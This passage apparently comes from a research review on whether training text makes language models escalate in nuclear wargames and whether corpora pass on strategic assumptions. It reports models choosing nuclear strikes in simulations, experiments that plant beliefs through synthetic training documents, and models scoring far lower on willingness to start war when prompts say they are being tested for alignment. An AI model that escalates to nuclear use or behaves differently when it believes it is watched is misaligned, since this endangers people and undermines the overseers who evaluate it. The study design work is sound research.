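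The next experiment matters most for establishing cause because it changed the training text. The researchers further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave each model standard fine-tuning in English and asked it 144 questions about China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave Chinese answers that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time (50% would mean no change). The other two sets also raised the figure, but by less.

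The comparison between the two kinds of news makes this convincing. Both covered the same topics and dates, so the extra effect of the scripted articles must come from how they presented events. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

Commercial models showed the pattern one would expect if similar text had influenced them. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to the same prompt in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

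The researchers then looked at 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the country's main language instead of English. In Good Authority, the team reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. They also can't know how closely their training of Llama resembles what companies do. Still, they found the text in open corpora, found signs of it in commercial models, and showed that training a model on it changes the model's answers. The only evidence so far for Touchent's explanation is the difference between languages.

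Their results also show that changing the language a model reasons in doesn't isolate one part of its training corpus. Training Llama on Chinese scripted news changed its answers in other languages, including English and especially Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. So a model reasoning in Japanese also draws on writers in other languages, and changing the language only changes how much each part of the corpus influences its answers.

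Testing a third language can at least separate the effect of one language from the effect of leaving English. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models about seven disputes between the United States and China in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, and scored the answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). They put each proposition in two opposite forms so that a model that agreed with everything would score zero. All eleven models were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. The shift in Portuguese was only 0.12 points, so most of the Mandarin effect is specific to Mandarin.

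Not every result follows this pattern. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, gave DeepSeek Chat 5 out of 10 in Chinese but only 1 out of 10 in English. Qwen and Kimi, also from Chinese companies, scored lower in English too, though only by one point each. If Chinese text were the main source of these models' position, that position should have been stronger in Chinese. DeepSeek's larger gap suggests that a developer's later training can outweigh the language of the corpus, or that some other difference between its Chinese and English answers is responsible.

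### Crises in Mandarin and Russian

League and Dawson note of the *Nature* paper that an opinion about Xi Jinping is very different from a decision to blockade an island. They list as an open question whether models escalate more or less when prompted in Mandarin or Russian. Payne ran his nuclear tournament only in English, and no one appears to have published a crisis simulation with Russian prompts.

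In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) set out to test eight models in English, Danish and Mandarin. The models were to play six parties in a dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland. When Adl and Williams checked their records, they couldn't confirm that any of the 526 Danish games or 517 Mandarin games had used a real model. Most showed signs of a stand-in program that produces artificial responses for testing. Adl and Williams therefore base their main conclusions on the English games, and the large differences between languages in their data aren't evidence about language models.

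Results from simpler cooperation games don't suggest that English makes models more aggressive in general. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pot that grows and is then divided among everyone, so each is tempted to let the others contribute. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared three models in English and Vietnamese, with six to ten runs per model. Cooperation tended to start higher in English and decline more smoothly.

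A translation can easily create a false difference between languages, as a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. For *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 games with five models in five languages and found that changing the size of the payoffs affected cooperation differently in each language. The payoffs in the game are penalties. A player who defects gets 6 instead of 10 if the opponent defects, and 0 instead of 2 if the opponent cooperates, so defecting always brings the smaller penalty. But the Chinese and Arabic versions, inherited from an earlier project, tell the player to maximize a reward. If a model takes the numbers as rewards, cooperating always brings the larger reward.

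A model could therefore look more cooperative in Chinese because it followed a badly worded instruction, regardless of what Chinese writers think about cooperation. Han and colleagues knew about the mismatch and treated the five versions as five different prompts. A crisis game has many more rules to translate, and bilingual readers would have to check each one before anyone could attribute a difference in escalation to the training data.

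## Is it the game, the role or the model that escalates?

In a wargame by League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, AI players stayed out of war until the designers gave one of them an objective. The players controlled Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states whose old border dispute had become a military crisis. In the first two versions, the players chose their own aims. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations in the first version but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour, and the states resolved the crisis without even a demonstration. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game escalated to nuclear war.

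The results suggest that escalation depends on a game's objectives and not on the model's disposition. That would contradict the third premise, that under pressure the disposition decides the move. But the researchers ran each version only a few times, without giving counts, and accept that this can't settle the question. Suppose they ran the last two versions three times each, and only the three games with the objective went nuclear. If three of the six games would have gone nuclear regardless of the objective, chance alone would put all three in that version one time in 20.

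League and Dawson's game also differed from Payne's nuclear tournament in that the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and at first had no specified goals. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. If the moves were still free-form in the last version, as seems likely, players can reach nuclear war without a menu. A menu could still make nuclear war more likely, since ten of the thirty options on Payne's escalation ladder are nuclear.

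*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the full paper on the benchmark that Scale AI announced. It includes a small check suggesting that a fixed list of options doesn't distort models' choices very much. Eight models could reject every listed option and write their own recommendation, which they did in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all four subjects, they wrote 40 recommendations, only one of which had a nuclear element. At least one of two expert coders matched 28 of the 40 to the option the model usually chose from the list.

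Red's objective may matter more than the menu. A player that has to settle a dispute on its own terms fails if it accepts a compromise, so the objective may have ruled out the peaceful options that the players used before. The objective "End the dispute at an acceptable cost" would also be explicit but would allow those options. If the players stayed peaceful under it, the cause of the escalation would be the content of Red's objective rather than the mere presence of one.

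### The same models in different games

Results from two other studies support League and Dawson's suggestion. Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, one with the benchmark's questions and the other with Touchent's board game about oranium.

In the benchmark's crisis scenarios, nearly all nuclear recommendations were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But in Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 launched at least 83% of the time in every position and language.

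The models were advisers in both studies, so the gap can't come from a difference between advising and leading. What a launch achieves is very different, though. In Touchent's game it wins at once against an enemy that can't retaliate, while the benchmark has no winner. For GPT-5.2, Payne's tournament adds two more set-ups:

| Set-up | Role | What nuclear use achieves | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
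| Benchmark | Adviser | Not specified | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Territory, at the risk of retaliation | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader | Territory, which decides the winner at the deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser | Certain victory | 83–100% of runs |

The middle rows of this table count games and the others count single decisions, which makes the leader role look more dangerous than it was. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 2% to 8% of its decisions, depending on how many of its final turns reached that level. This is fairly close to its rate as an adviser in the benchmark.

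*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants in geopolitical simulations. In nearly every case, both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The human increase can't have come from a training corpus, so the way the scenario unfolded probably led both groups to escalate. The size of the increase still varied between models, and was largest for Mistral and smallest for Qwen.

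### What Payne's prompts supplied

The goals in Payne's tournament came partly from the scenario texts, which also contained beliefs about conflict. They state three of the four strategic assumptions from the Orvia example almost outright:

| Strategic assumption | In Payne's prompts |
|---|---|
| A concession invites the next demand | Backing down triggers challenges around the world (power transition) |
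| A small loss sets off a cascade | Looking weak triggers a cascade of defections (alliance test) |
| Whoever strikes first wins | The side that strikes first will probably survive and dominate (first strike) |
| Limited nuclear use can be controlled | Not stated in any scenario |

A model that repeats one of the first three may only be repeating its prompt. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, explaining that "the window for preemptive action is closing". The prompt contains almost the same sentence, along with a statement that success requires decisive nuclear action.

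The phrase "this opportunity may not come again", from the power-transition games, is harder to trace. Payne presents it as evidence that the models reason about closing windows of opportunity, as theories about rising and declining powers predict. But Claude attributed the phrase to the scenario on one turn and to an instruction on another. It isn't in the prompts that Payne printed, so either the models received text that his appendix leaves out or Claude misreported its briefing. If the phrase was in the briefing, it is poor evidence that the models produced the idea unprompted.

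Other wording also came from the prompts. The models wrote about rungs and the escalation ladder, and Payne acknowledges that the prompts mentioned "escalation control" and "action rung". He thinks it more significant that the models also reasoned about thresholds and gradual steps, which the prompts didn't explain. He is less careful about the models' views of one another, which he says emerged organically. One of his examples is GPT-5.2's judgement that Gemini's leader was given to dramatic gestures and had a dangerously high tolerance for risk, but both descriptions are in the intelligence briefing on that leader.

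The required answer format may also have favoured escalation. Each model had to compare its move with the one it expected from its opponent. It had to explain why a milder move was strategically optimal, but for an equal or stronger move it only had to explain why it accepted the risk.

The belief that limited nuclear use can be controlled is more likely to have come from the models themselves. Although one scenario warns that any miscalculation could be catastrophic, Claude described a limited nuclear strike as "keeping the door open for de-escalation", and GPT-5.2 called its own strikes controlled. Payne suggests that this belief may come from training data, which include Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. But the prompts also contain hints of it. State Alpha's doctrine is "flexible response with escalation control", and a menu that lists "Limited Nuclear Use"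 below five more severe options implies that a nuclear war could stop there.

Payne answers the objection that his prompts primed the models by arguing that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the three behaved very differently with the same briefings. This shows that the prompts didn't determine every move. Claude, for example, read the same warning of an imminent attack as Gemini, but noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. But the briefings could have made all three models more aggressive by the same amount without changing the differences between them. Only running the game without those sentences in the briefings could show how much they contributed.

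Other studies have varied the wording, with mixed results. Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. These significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations only for DeepSeek (by 8.3 percentage points), GPT-5.2 (4.2) and GLM (4.1). In Adl and Williams's English-language games about Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Emphasizing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its original level. However, the possibility of coercion changes the situation as well as the wording, so an adviser should take it into account.

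### Playing a leader

Payne also gave the leaders personalities. President Alpha is cautious and intellectual but worried about looking weak, with a moderate tolerance for risk. Premier Beta is cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. A model that escalates as Beta may be playing the part well, and might never recommend those moves in the role of an adviser.

Some of what Payne describes as Gemini's character appears to come from the role of Beta. He calls Gemini "the Madman" for using unpredictability as a strategy, and quotes its references to its "intuitive with bravado" style, a phrase from Beta's profile. One of the three quotations he uses to illustrate Gemini's unpredictability is from Claude playing Beta, according to a footnote. But the role didn't affect every model equally. Payne reports that all three models played both leaders, yet unpredictability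 featured as a strategy in 29% of Gemini's turns, 14% of Claude's and none of GPT-5.2's.

The accidents in the tournament suggest that a leader's position mattered more than the leader's personality. Alpha had 34 of the 46 accidents, which Payne attributes to Alpha making more of the nuclear-level moves, including signals and threats, that could trigger one. Alpha's cautious president therefore apparently made such moves much more often than the rival side's risk-tolerant premier. But Alpha was the aggressor in every game, had the larger nuclear arsenal, and was told in one briefing to rely on nuclear deterrence, so a leader of any temperament might have done the same. The difference between the sides also weakens Payne's reply about priming. He argues that if the models had imported assumptions from their side's historical counterpart, their behaviour would have varied with the side they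 played, and their use of nuclear-level moves apparently did vary in this way.

In the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, simulated players described as pacifists and those described as sociopaths also made similar choices. But these players were advisers in a discussion, and a model may respond differently when the prompt makes it the head of state.

Models acting as advisers can be cautious or aggressive. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI version of the US National Security Council acted more cautiously than a human one. China backed down when it faced the human council but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI one. This is only an illustration, because the opponent adapted to each council and the models of 2024 are now old. Touchent's advisers often recommended a nuclear launch. None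 of these studies changed only the role by giving one model the same facts, rules and goal, first as president and then as the president's adviser.

### A temperature setting and a request to reflect

Users can also reduce escalation without changing the rules of the game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran only the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation simulation, using Mistral 7B, a small open model. It tested two kinds of change that users can make without technical training.

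One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If $z_i$ is the score a model gives to a possible next piece of text, it chooses that piece with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At a low temperature, the model almost always chooses the piece with the highest score.

The other change was to add fewer than 50 words to the prompt, in one of three versions. The first version summarized research on how conflicts escalate. In the other two, each nation had to write down its private thoughts before acting, about balancing its objectives against unwanted reactions in one and about ways to de-escalate in the other. Each version had ten runs.

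| Change | Mean escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The temperature result is more informative about dispositions, because lowering the temperature gives the model no new goal or information. Suppose a nation chooses a mild action 90% of the time and a violent one 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the violent action falls to about 1.2%. This is an approximation, since temperature applies to pieces of text rather than whole actions. But it shows how much of a high escalation score can come from moves other than the model's most likely one, especially when a nuclear strike counts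 for 60 points and posturing for only 4.

In a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations similarly came from prompts that it answered without recommending nuclear use in at least one other run. But randomness doesn't explain every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

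The research summary helped much less than the request to think about de-escalation. This fits the distinction between knowing about escalation and acting on that knowledge. It also gives a small reason to doubt that Panda and Reddie's proposal to write more about restraint would work, although putting a summary in a prompt is very different from training a model on a large body of text.

When asked to reflect on de-escalation, the model took no nuclear actions. These were already rare without the reflection, at about six across all ten runs. Escalation still increased over the fourteen days, but the score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the reflection.

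Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model is limited evidence for that conclusion. They chose Mistral as a hard test because they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. If the scores are comparable, however, its starting score was lower than those of three of the five original models in the same scenario. If a few words can make a model calmer, a different user could presumably make it more aggressive in the same way.

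### France always invades Russia

A model may also choose a move by recalling history. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The players seem to have been reciting history, since a general belief in attacking first might have led them to invade earlier or attack another country.

League and Dawson compare this with a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues at MIT and Boston University, who gave models "counterfactual" tasks, which are familiar tasks with a changed rule, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. The models did worse with the changed rule, which suggests that they relied partly on remembered patterns. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the drop is no guide to current models. The Napoleonic games suggest that models still recite remembered patterns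 in wargames, but League and Dawson don't report how many games they ran or which model played.

Recitation of history doesn't explain the nuclear tournament well, because the real Cold War crises it resembles all ended without nuclear use. A model repeating the Cuban Missile Crisis would have withdrawn its missiles, but no model in the tournament conceded anything. Payne makes much the same argument in reply to the charge that the models were primed. The argument doesn't rule out that the models were reciting other texts, such as thrillers and strategists' hypothetical examples, in which states do use nuclear weapons.

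It can be hard to tell recitation from good advice. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers from their benchmark, 25% of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The scenarios were written to fit many states, so the models must have learned the policy in training. A Chinese leader would presumably want an adviser to know it. But if the scenario stated that China had abandoned the policy a year earlier, a model that still based its advice on it would be reciting.

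### Dispositions that need a trigger

The game's objectives and the model's disposition can both explain escalation, although League and Dawson present them as competing explanations. When a wine glass breaks, it breaks both because something struck it and because it was already fragile. A steel cup would survive the same blow. Similarly, a model that uses nuclear weapons only when it has an objective can have a disposition to escalate when it has one. The earlier definition of a disposition allows for this, because the objective is part of the situation $s$.

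Changing the game therefore shows that the game matters, but it can't show that the model doesn't. For that, a researcher also has to put different models in the same game. Let $Y(m,g)$ be how much model $m$ escalates in game $g$. The difference between two models' reactions to a change from game $g_0$ to game $g_1$ is

$$\big[Y(m_1,g_1)-Y(m_1,g_0)\big]-\big[Y(m_2,g_1)-Y(m_2,g_0)\big]$$

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2's average action was 122 points higher in games with deadlines than in games without them, while Claude's was only 11 points higher. Something about the deadline games affected GPT-5.2 far more than Claude. Because the game's effect depended on the model, it makes little sense to split GPT-5.2's escalation into a percentage from the game and a percentage from the model.

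A model that escalates in a game doesn't necessarily have a disposition to escalate. If nuclear use is the only way to achieve an objective, almost any competent player who accepts the game will choose it. That choice shows a disposition to follow instructions, which may be dangerous but isn't a belief about conflict. Escalation is better evidence of a model's strategic assumptions when restraint would have served the objective equally well.

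The philosophy of dispositions describes two further complications. An object can have a disposition that doesn't show, as when a fragile glass survives a fall because it is packed in foam. The reflection on de-escalation may work the same way, since it reduces escalation only while it is in the prompt. An object can also appear to have a disposition it lacks, as when a sturdy pot filled with explosives shatters at a light tap. Similarly, a prompt stating that whoever strikes first will survive may produce a first strike from a model that does not generally favor striking first.

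Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Keep the same | What less escalation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the beliefs about conflict from the prompt | Model, role, rules and goal | The model had accepted the scenario's premises |
| Make the model an adviser instead of a leader | Model, facts, rules and goal | It had been playing a character |
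| Reward a settlement as much as a victory | Model, role and facts | It had been pursuing the reward |
| Replace a historical setting with an invented one | Model, role, rules and balance of forces | It had been reciting |
| Use a different model | Everything in the game | The two models have different dispositions |

More than one of these changes could reduce escalation, because a model can play a character and pursue a reward at the same time. If none of the first four makes much difference, a strategic assumption becomes a more plausible explanation.

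An even more direct test is to make a concession the best way to achieve the goal. Suppose Orvia's president wants above all to recover the customs post, and Tesk offers to return it permanently if Orvia moves its patrols two kilometres back from the river. Tesk has always kept its agreements, and neutral observers will guarantee this one. A model that pursues only the president's goal should recommend accepting. If a model recommends refusing in most runs and under most wordings, it is probably relying on a belief that came from neither the goal nor the rules.

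## How transmission could be tested

A model that refuses Tesk's generous offer has a disposition, but the refusal alone isn't enough to tell where that disposition came from. The most direct way to find out is to change a suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's choices change. Researchers can change the game or the training text. They can also compare existing versions of a model, estimate which documents influenced it, or measure its internal activity. These methods are less direct, but some require far fewer resources.

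### One model in four kinds of game

League and Dawson propose three studies. The first would look for the origin of escalation using one scenario and one fixed version of one model, so that a company's update can't change the model partway through. It would have four kinds of game, since the prompt would either give the players a goal or let them choose their own, and the players would either pick moves from a menu or write them freely.

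Let $E_{gm}$ be the escalation rate, with $g=1$ for a given goal and $m=1$ for a menu. The difference

$$(E_{11}-E_{01})-(E_{10}-E_{00})$$

shows whether a given goal matters more when there is a menu. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 300 games and escalation rates near 50%, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point effect of the goal or of the menu. But it could detect the combined effect in the formula only if that were about twice as large.

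A menu also makes escalation easier to score. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that earlier games limited models to 7 or 27 types of move, or to 21 yes-or-no choices. Someone has to judge how severe a free-form move is, and a lenient judge could make the free-form games look less escalatory than they were. Judges should therefore score moves from both formats, rewritten in the same style, without knowing which came from a menu.

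If the model escalates only when it has a goal that rules out compromise, that would be evidence against transmission as an explanation of the earlier games. If it escalates equally in all four versions, neither the goal nor the menu explains its behaviour. The cause could still be pretraining, fine-tuning or something in the scenario that all four versions share.

League and Dawson's second study would test when a model stops reciting history. It would start with a scenario that matches the historical record exactly and then change more and more of the facts. For example, Napoleon's France could first face a stronger Russian army, then gain a favourable treaty, then lose its route east. League and Dawson expect a model to be less likely to recite history when it has detailed information about the state of the game. If a model playing France stopped invading as soon as invasion became a bad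 idea, recitation would be a poor explanation for its decisions, although those decisions could still reflect a general belief about conflict.

The third study would repeat the first two on many models, because a finding about one model may not apply to others.

### Why a thousand runs can't reveal a bias

Suppose that over many games a model's average escalation is

$$\bar y=\mu+b+\bar e$$

where $\mu$ is the level an unbiased player would show, $b$ is the model's bias and $\bar e$ is chance variation. Running more games brings $\bar e$ closer to zero but does nothing to $b$. League and Dawson compare the bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which adds the same few ounces however often the butcher weighs the steak. Repetition can still show that a model behaves differently in two games. To find the bias itself, a researcher needs something outside the model for comparison.

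Counting every answer as separate evidence can also make a result look far more precise than it is. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 answers. Half the prompts included an extra sentence describing the question as a test of the model's alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error on this 13.4-point fall would be about half a point. Chupilkin's margin, which accounts for the answers coming from only 20 models, was 2.8 points.

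After Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to 0.06, it was too close to zero for a test of transmission to show the effect of a more peaceful corpus. The extra sentence also changed which factors mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 with it. A researcher who wants to know how a model normally decides should avoid announcing a test, or run the experiment with and without the announcement.

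### Teaching opposite lessons from the same crises

Testing transmission requires comparing models trained on different text. The study by Tice and colleagues is a good template, because they gave every model the same fine-tuning and included test questions for which they had generated no documents. The same approach could test whether models learn from training text to assume that a concession invites the next demand.

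The researcher would start with several copies of an open base model, such as OLMo 3, and write a few thousand outlines of invented crises. Each outline would specify the countries, the balance of forces, the type of document and its length. A language model would then turn each outline into three documents. In the coercion version, states that concede soon face new demands, and states that stand firm are left in peace. In the reassurance version, concessions settle the dispute and firmness leads to war. The neutral version recounts the same crisis but leaves out what followed from either choice.

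The coercion and reassurance documents should contain equal numbers of concessions and refusals. Otherwise, a model could copy the more common move without learning anything about its consequences. Equal numbers also give both versions the same mix of good and bad outcomes. None of the documents should mention AI, since the aim is to test whether writing about states can influence an AI adviser.

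The researcher would train each copy on one set of documents and then fine-tune all the copies in the same way. The researcher would first ask each copy what usually follows a concession, because a copy that hasn't learned the lesson can't show whether the lesson affects its choices. The copies would then face crises that the documents never described, such as the Orvia standoff, and ordinary bargaining over wages or rent. Every test would have versions with and without pressure, preferably with separate versions for deadlines and losing positions.

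| Result after fine-tuning | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Coercion-trained models concede less than neutral ones, and reassurance-trained models concede more | The text passed on the assumption |
| The same difference appears in wage talks | The models learned a general belief about bargaining |
| The difference appears only under pressure | The disposition needs a trigger |
| Coercion and reassurance training both reduce concessions equally | Training on stories with outcomes mattered, but the lesson didn't |
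| A difference in the base models disappears | Fine-tuning removed the disposition |
| Models repeat opposite lessons but make the same choices | They gained knowledge without a disposition |

The last three results would be evidence against transmission. The final one would be the strongest evidence, especially if it held for large amounts of text and without fine-tuning.

The tests need situations in which models escalate only some of the time. In the English-language geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models took more risks when a choice was framed as a loss, but they chose the most escalatory option only once in more than 700 decisions. Even if a corpus doubled that rate, detecting the change would take more than 16,000 decisions per group. Measuring how often models concede or stand firm would be more useful than counting nuclear strikes.

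### A version of the experiment about trust

No one appears to have published this experiment with strategic text. In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) claim to have trained two large models on military doctrine, campaign histories and wargames. The results they highlight cover plan quality, consistency with doctrine and forecast accuracy, which don't show whether the training made a model escalate. The claims are also hard to believe, because they report that the larger model's training run processed about 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of 2 billion, which would mean roughly a thousand passes through the same text.

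Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used almost the same design to study trust. They generated four sets of about 12,400 documents each from 1,625 scenarios of ordinary AI use. The tasks and settings were the same in every set, but the users' usual motive differed: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate interests, or simply finishing the task. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

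In one test, the model had ten dollars and chose how much to send to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return some of it. When that player had a record of ten exploitative exchanges, models trained on the antisocial documents sent 8 cents on average, while those trained on the prosocial documents sent $4.30. When a random device with the same record decided the return, the antisocial models sent $7.19. They had learned to distrust people in particular, so general caution about money can't explain why they sent so little to the other player.

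This experiment is closer to a book about strategy than most earlier ones, because the documents described other people and not mainly the model. The researchers also made a second antisocial set that suppressed descriptions of how AI assistants behave, and the resulting models still believed that users were exploitative. In a fishing game, five players shared a lake whose fish stock doubled each month up to a limit. Four unmodified models and a prosocial fifth player sustained the stock for a year in 14 of 15 runs. When the fifth player was trained on either antisocial set, the stock never lasted the year.

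The experiment also shows that a neutral corpus is necessary, because training on synthetic documents evidently changed how the models played in ways unrelated to the intended lesson. Both the prosocial and the antisocial models sent more money to strangers than the original model did. Groups of only prosocial models sustained the lake for a year in only 6 of 15 runs, while groups of the original model did so in all 5 of their runs.

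Beliefs and choices didn't always change together either. When the other player was an AI user with a generous record, both kinds of model expected about $15 back if they sent all their money, but the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial ones $3.70. If the same happened with strategic text, a model could become less willing to concede without expecting concessions to turn out any worse.

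Most of these results held when Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo, but the antisocial OLMo models expected slightly larger returns than the prosocial ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effects would persist after a developer's fine-tuning, because the researchers added the documents to a model that had already been fine-tuned. For the fishing game, they trained the models to use tools for only 100 further steps.

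One study mixed antisocial documents with web text in different proportions, keeping the total amount of training fixed. When these documents made up 1% of the tokens, models endorsed the antisocial claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. A similar experiment on strategic assumptions could use strategic documents as 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the tokens. Counting the escalatory and conciliatory passages in a real corpus would show which of these shares is closest to ordinary training.

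### How many games and how many models

Suppose coercion-trained models escalate in 60% of games and neutral ones in 45%. The number of games needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1=0.60$, $p_2=0.45$ and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 173 games per group.

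But 173 games with one model from each group would only show that those two models differ. Two copies trained on the same documents can also end up different, because the training program starts with different random settings or presents the text in another order. The trained model is therefore the unit of evidence, and the researcher needs several for each corpus. If a researcher trains $k$ models on a corpus and each plays $m$ games, the variance of their average escalation rate is

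$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true escalation rate between models trained on the same corpus. More games reduce only the second term.

With 100 games per model and a $\sigma$ of 5 percentage points, detecting the difference between 60% and 45% takes about five training runs per corpus. If $\sigma$ is 10 points, it takes about ten runs, and even an unlimited number of games would only reduce this to eight or nine. Three runs, the number Kumar and colleagues used for each condition, would reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more if $\sigma$ were 5. Nobody knows $\sigma$ for crisis decisions, so a pilot study should measure it first.

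Each training run should also use newly generated documents. If every run uses the same ones, the experiment can't show whether an effect comes from the lesson or from some accidental feature of those texts.

Three corpora at three doses, plus one shared condition with no added documents, make ten conditions, or 50 trained models at five runs each. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip for each of their models, so training 50 that way would take about a million hours. Continuing the training of an existing base model would take far less computing, particularly if it meant training a small adapter instead of all the model's parameters. However, the documents would then come late in training, when they may have more influence than books scattered through a normal corpus.

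### When does the lean appear?

Developers of fully open models also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. A researcher can ask each checkpoint the same crisis questions to see when a preference for standing firm appears, without having to train a model.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and fine-tuned versions of seven open-weight models. They described clashes between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably, then asked the opposite question. They swapped the order of the countries and measured

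$$\log P(\text{A})-\log P(\text{B})$$

which is zero if the model favours neither answer. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, not significantly different from zero. The fine-tuned version scored +2.91, which means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Since the base model had trained largely on Chinese text, this is good evidence against the simple idea that Chinese text produces pro-Chinese answers.

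In six of the seven pairs, fine-tuning shifted the model towards the position one would expect from the developer's country, though a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that their questions didn't bring out. Mistral's base model, for example, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%.

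Results on other subjects differ. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned Qwen3 models and suggests that a slant on economic questions may begin in pretraining and grow later. Ceron and colleagues likewise found that, on domestic policy, most base models already leaned the same way as their corpora. Where a lean comes from may depend on the subject, so none of these results can replace a test on crises.

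Fine-tuning covers several kinds of training, so comparing one checkpoint from before it with one from after would usually not show where the change occurred. OLMo 3 has public checkpoints from separate stages of fine-tuning. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) used them to test whether later training affected how well the models imitated changes in people's beliefs, and found no general trend. The same checkpoints could show whether a refusal to concede appears after training on example answers, preferences or tasks with checkable answers.

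If a model didn't refuse to concede at the end of pretraining but did after fine-tuning, that would count against the idea that the refusal came from books about strategy, though it could still have come from the fine-tuning examples. But an early checkpoint may show no such refusal simply because it can't follow the scenario. The test should therefore include equally complicated crises with one clearly right move, and researchers should draw conclusions only from checkpoints that can find that move.

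Even a sudden change in behavior between two checkpoints doesn't identify the cause, because the model also became more capable. To separate the effect of the suspected text from that of greater capability, researchers could continue training from the earlier checkpoint with and without that text. Testing one finished model in different languages, as Touchent did, is even less direct than comparing checkpoints, because the training stays the same.

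### Tracing a decision to documents

Retraining a model once for every document in its corpus would be impossible. Influence functions instead estimate what would happen if a document counted slightly more in training. For a document $z$, the estimate is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

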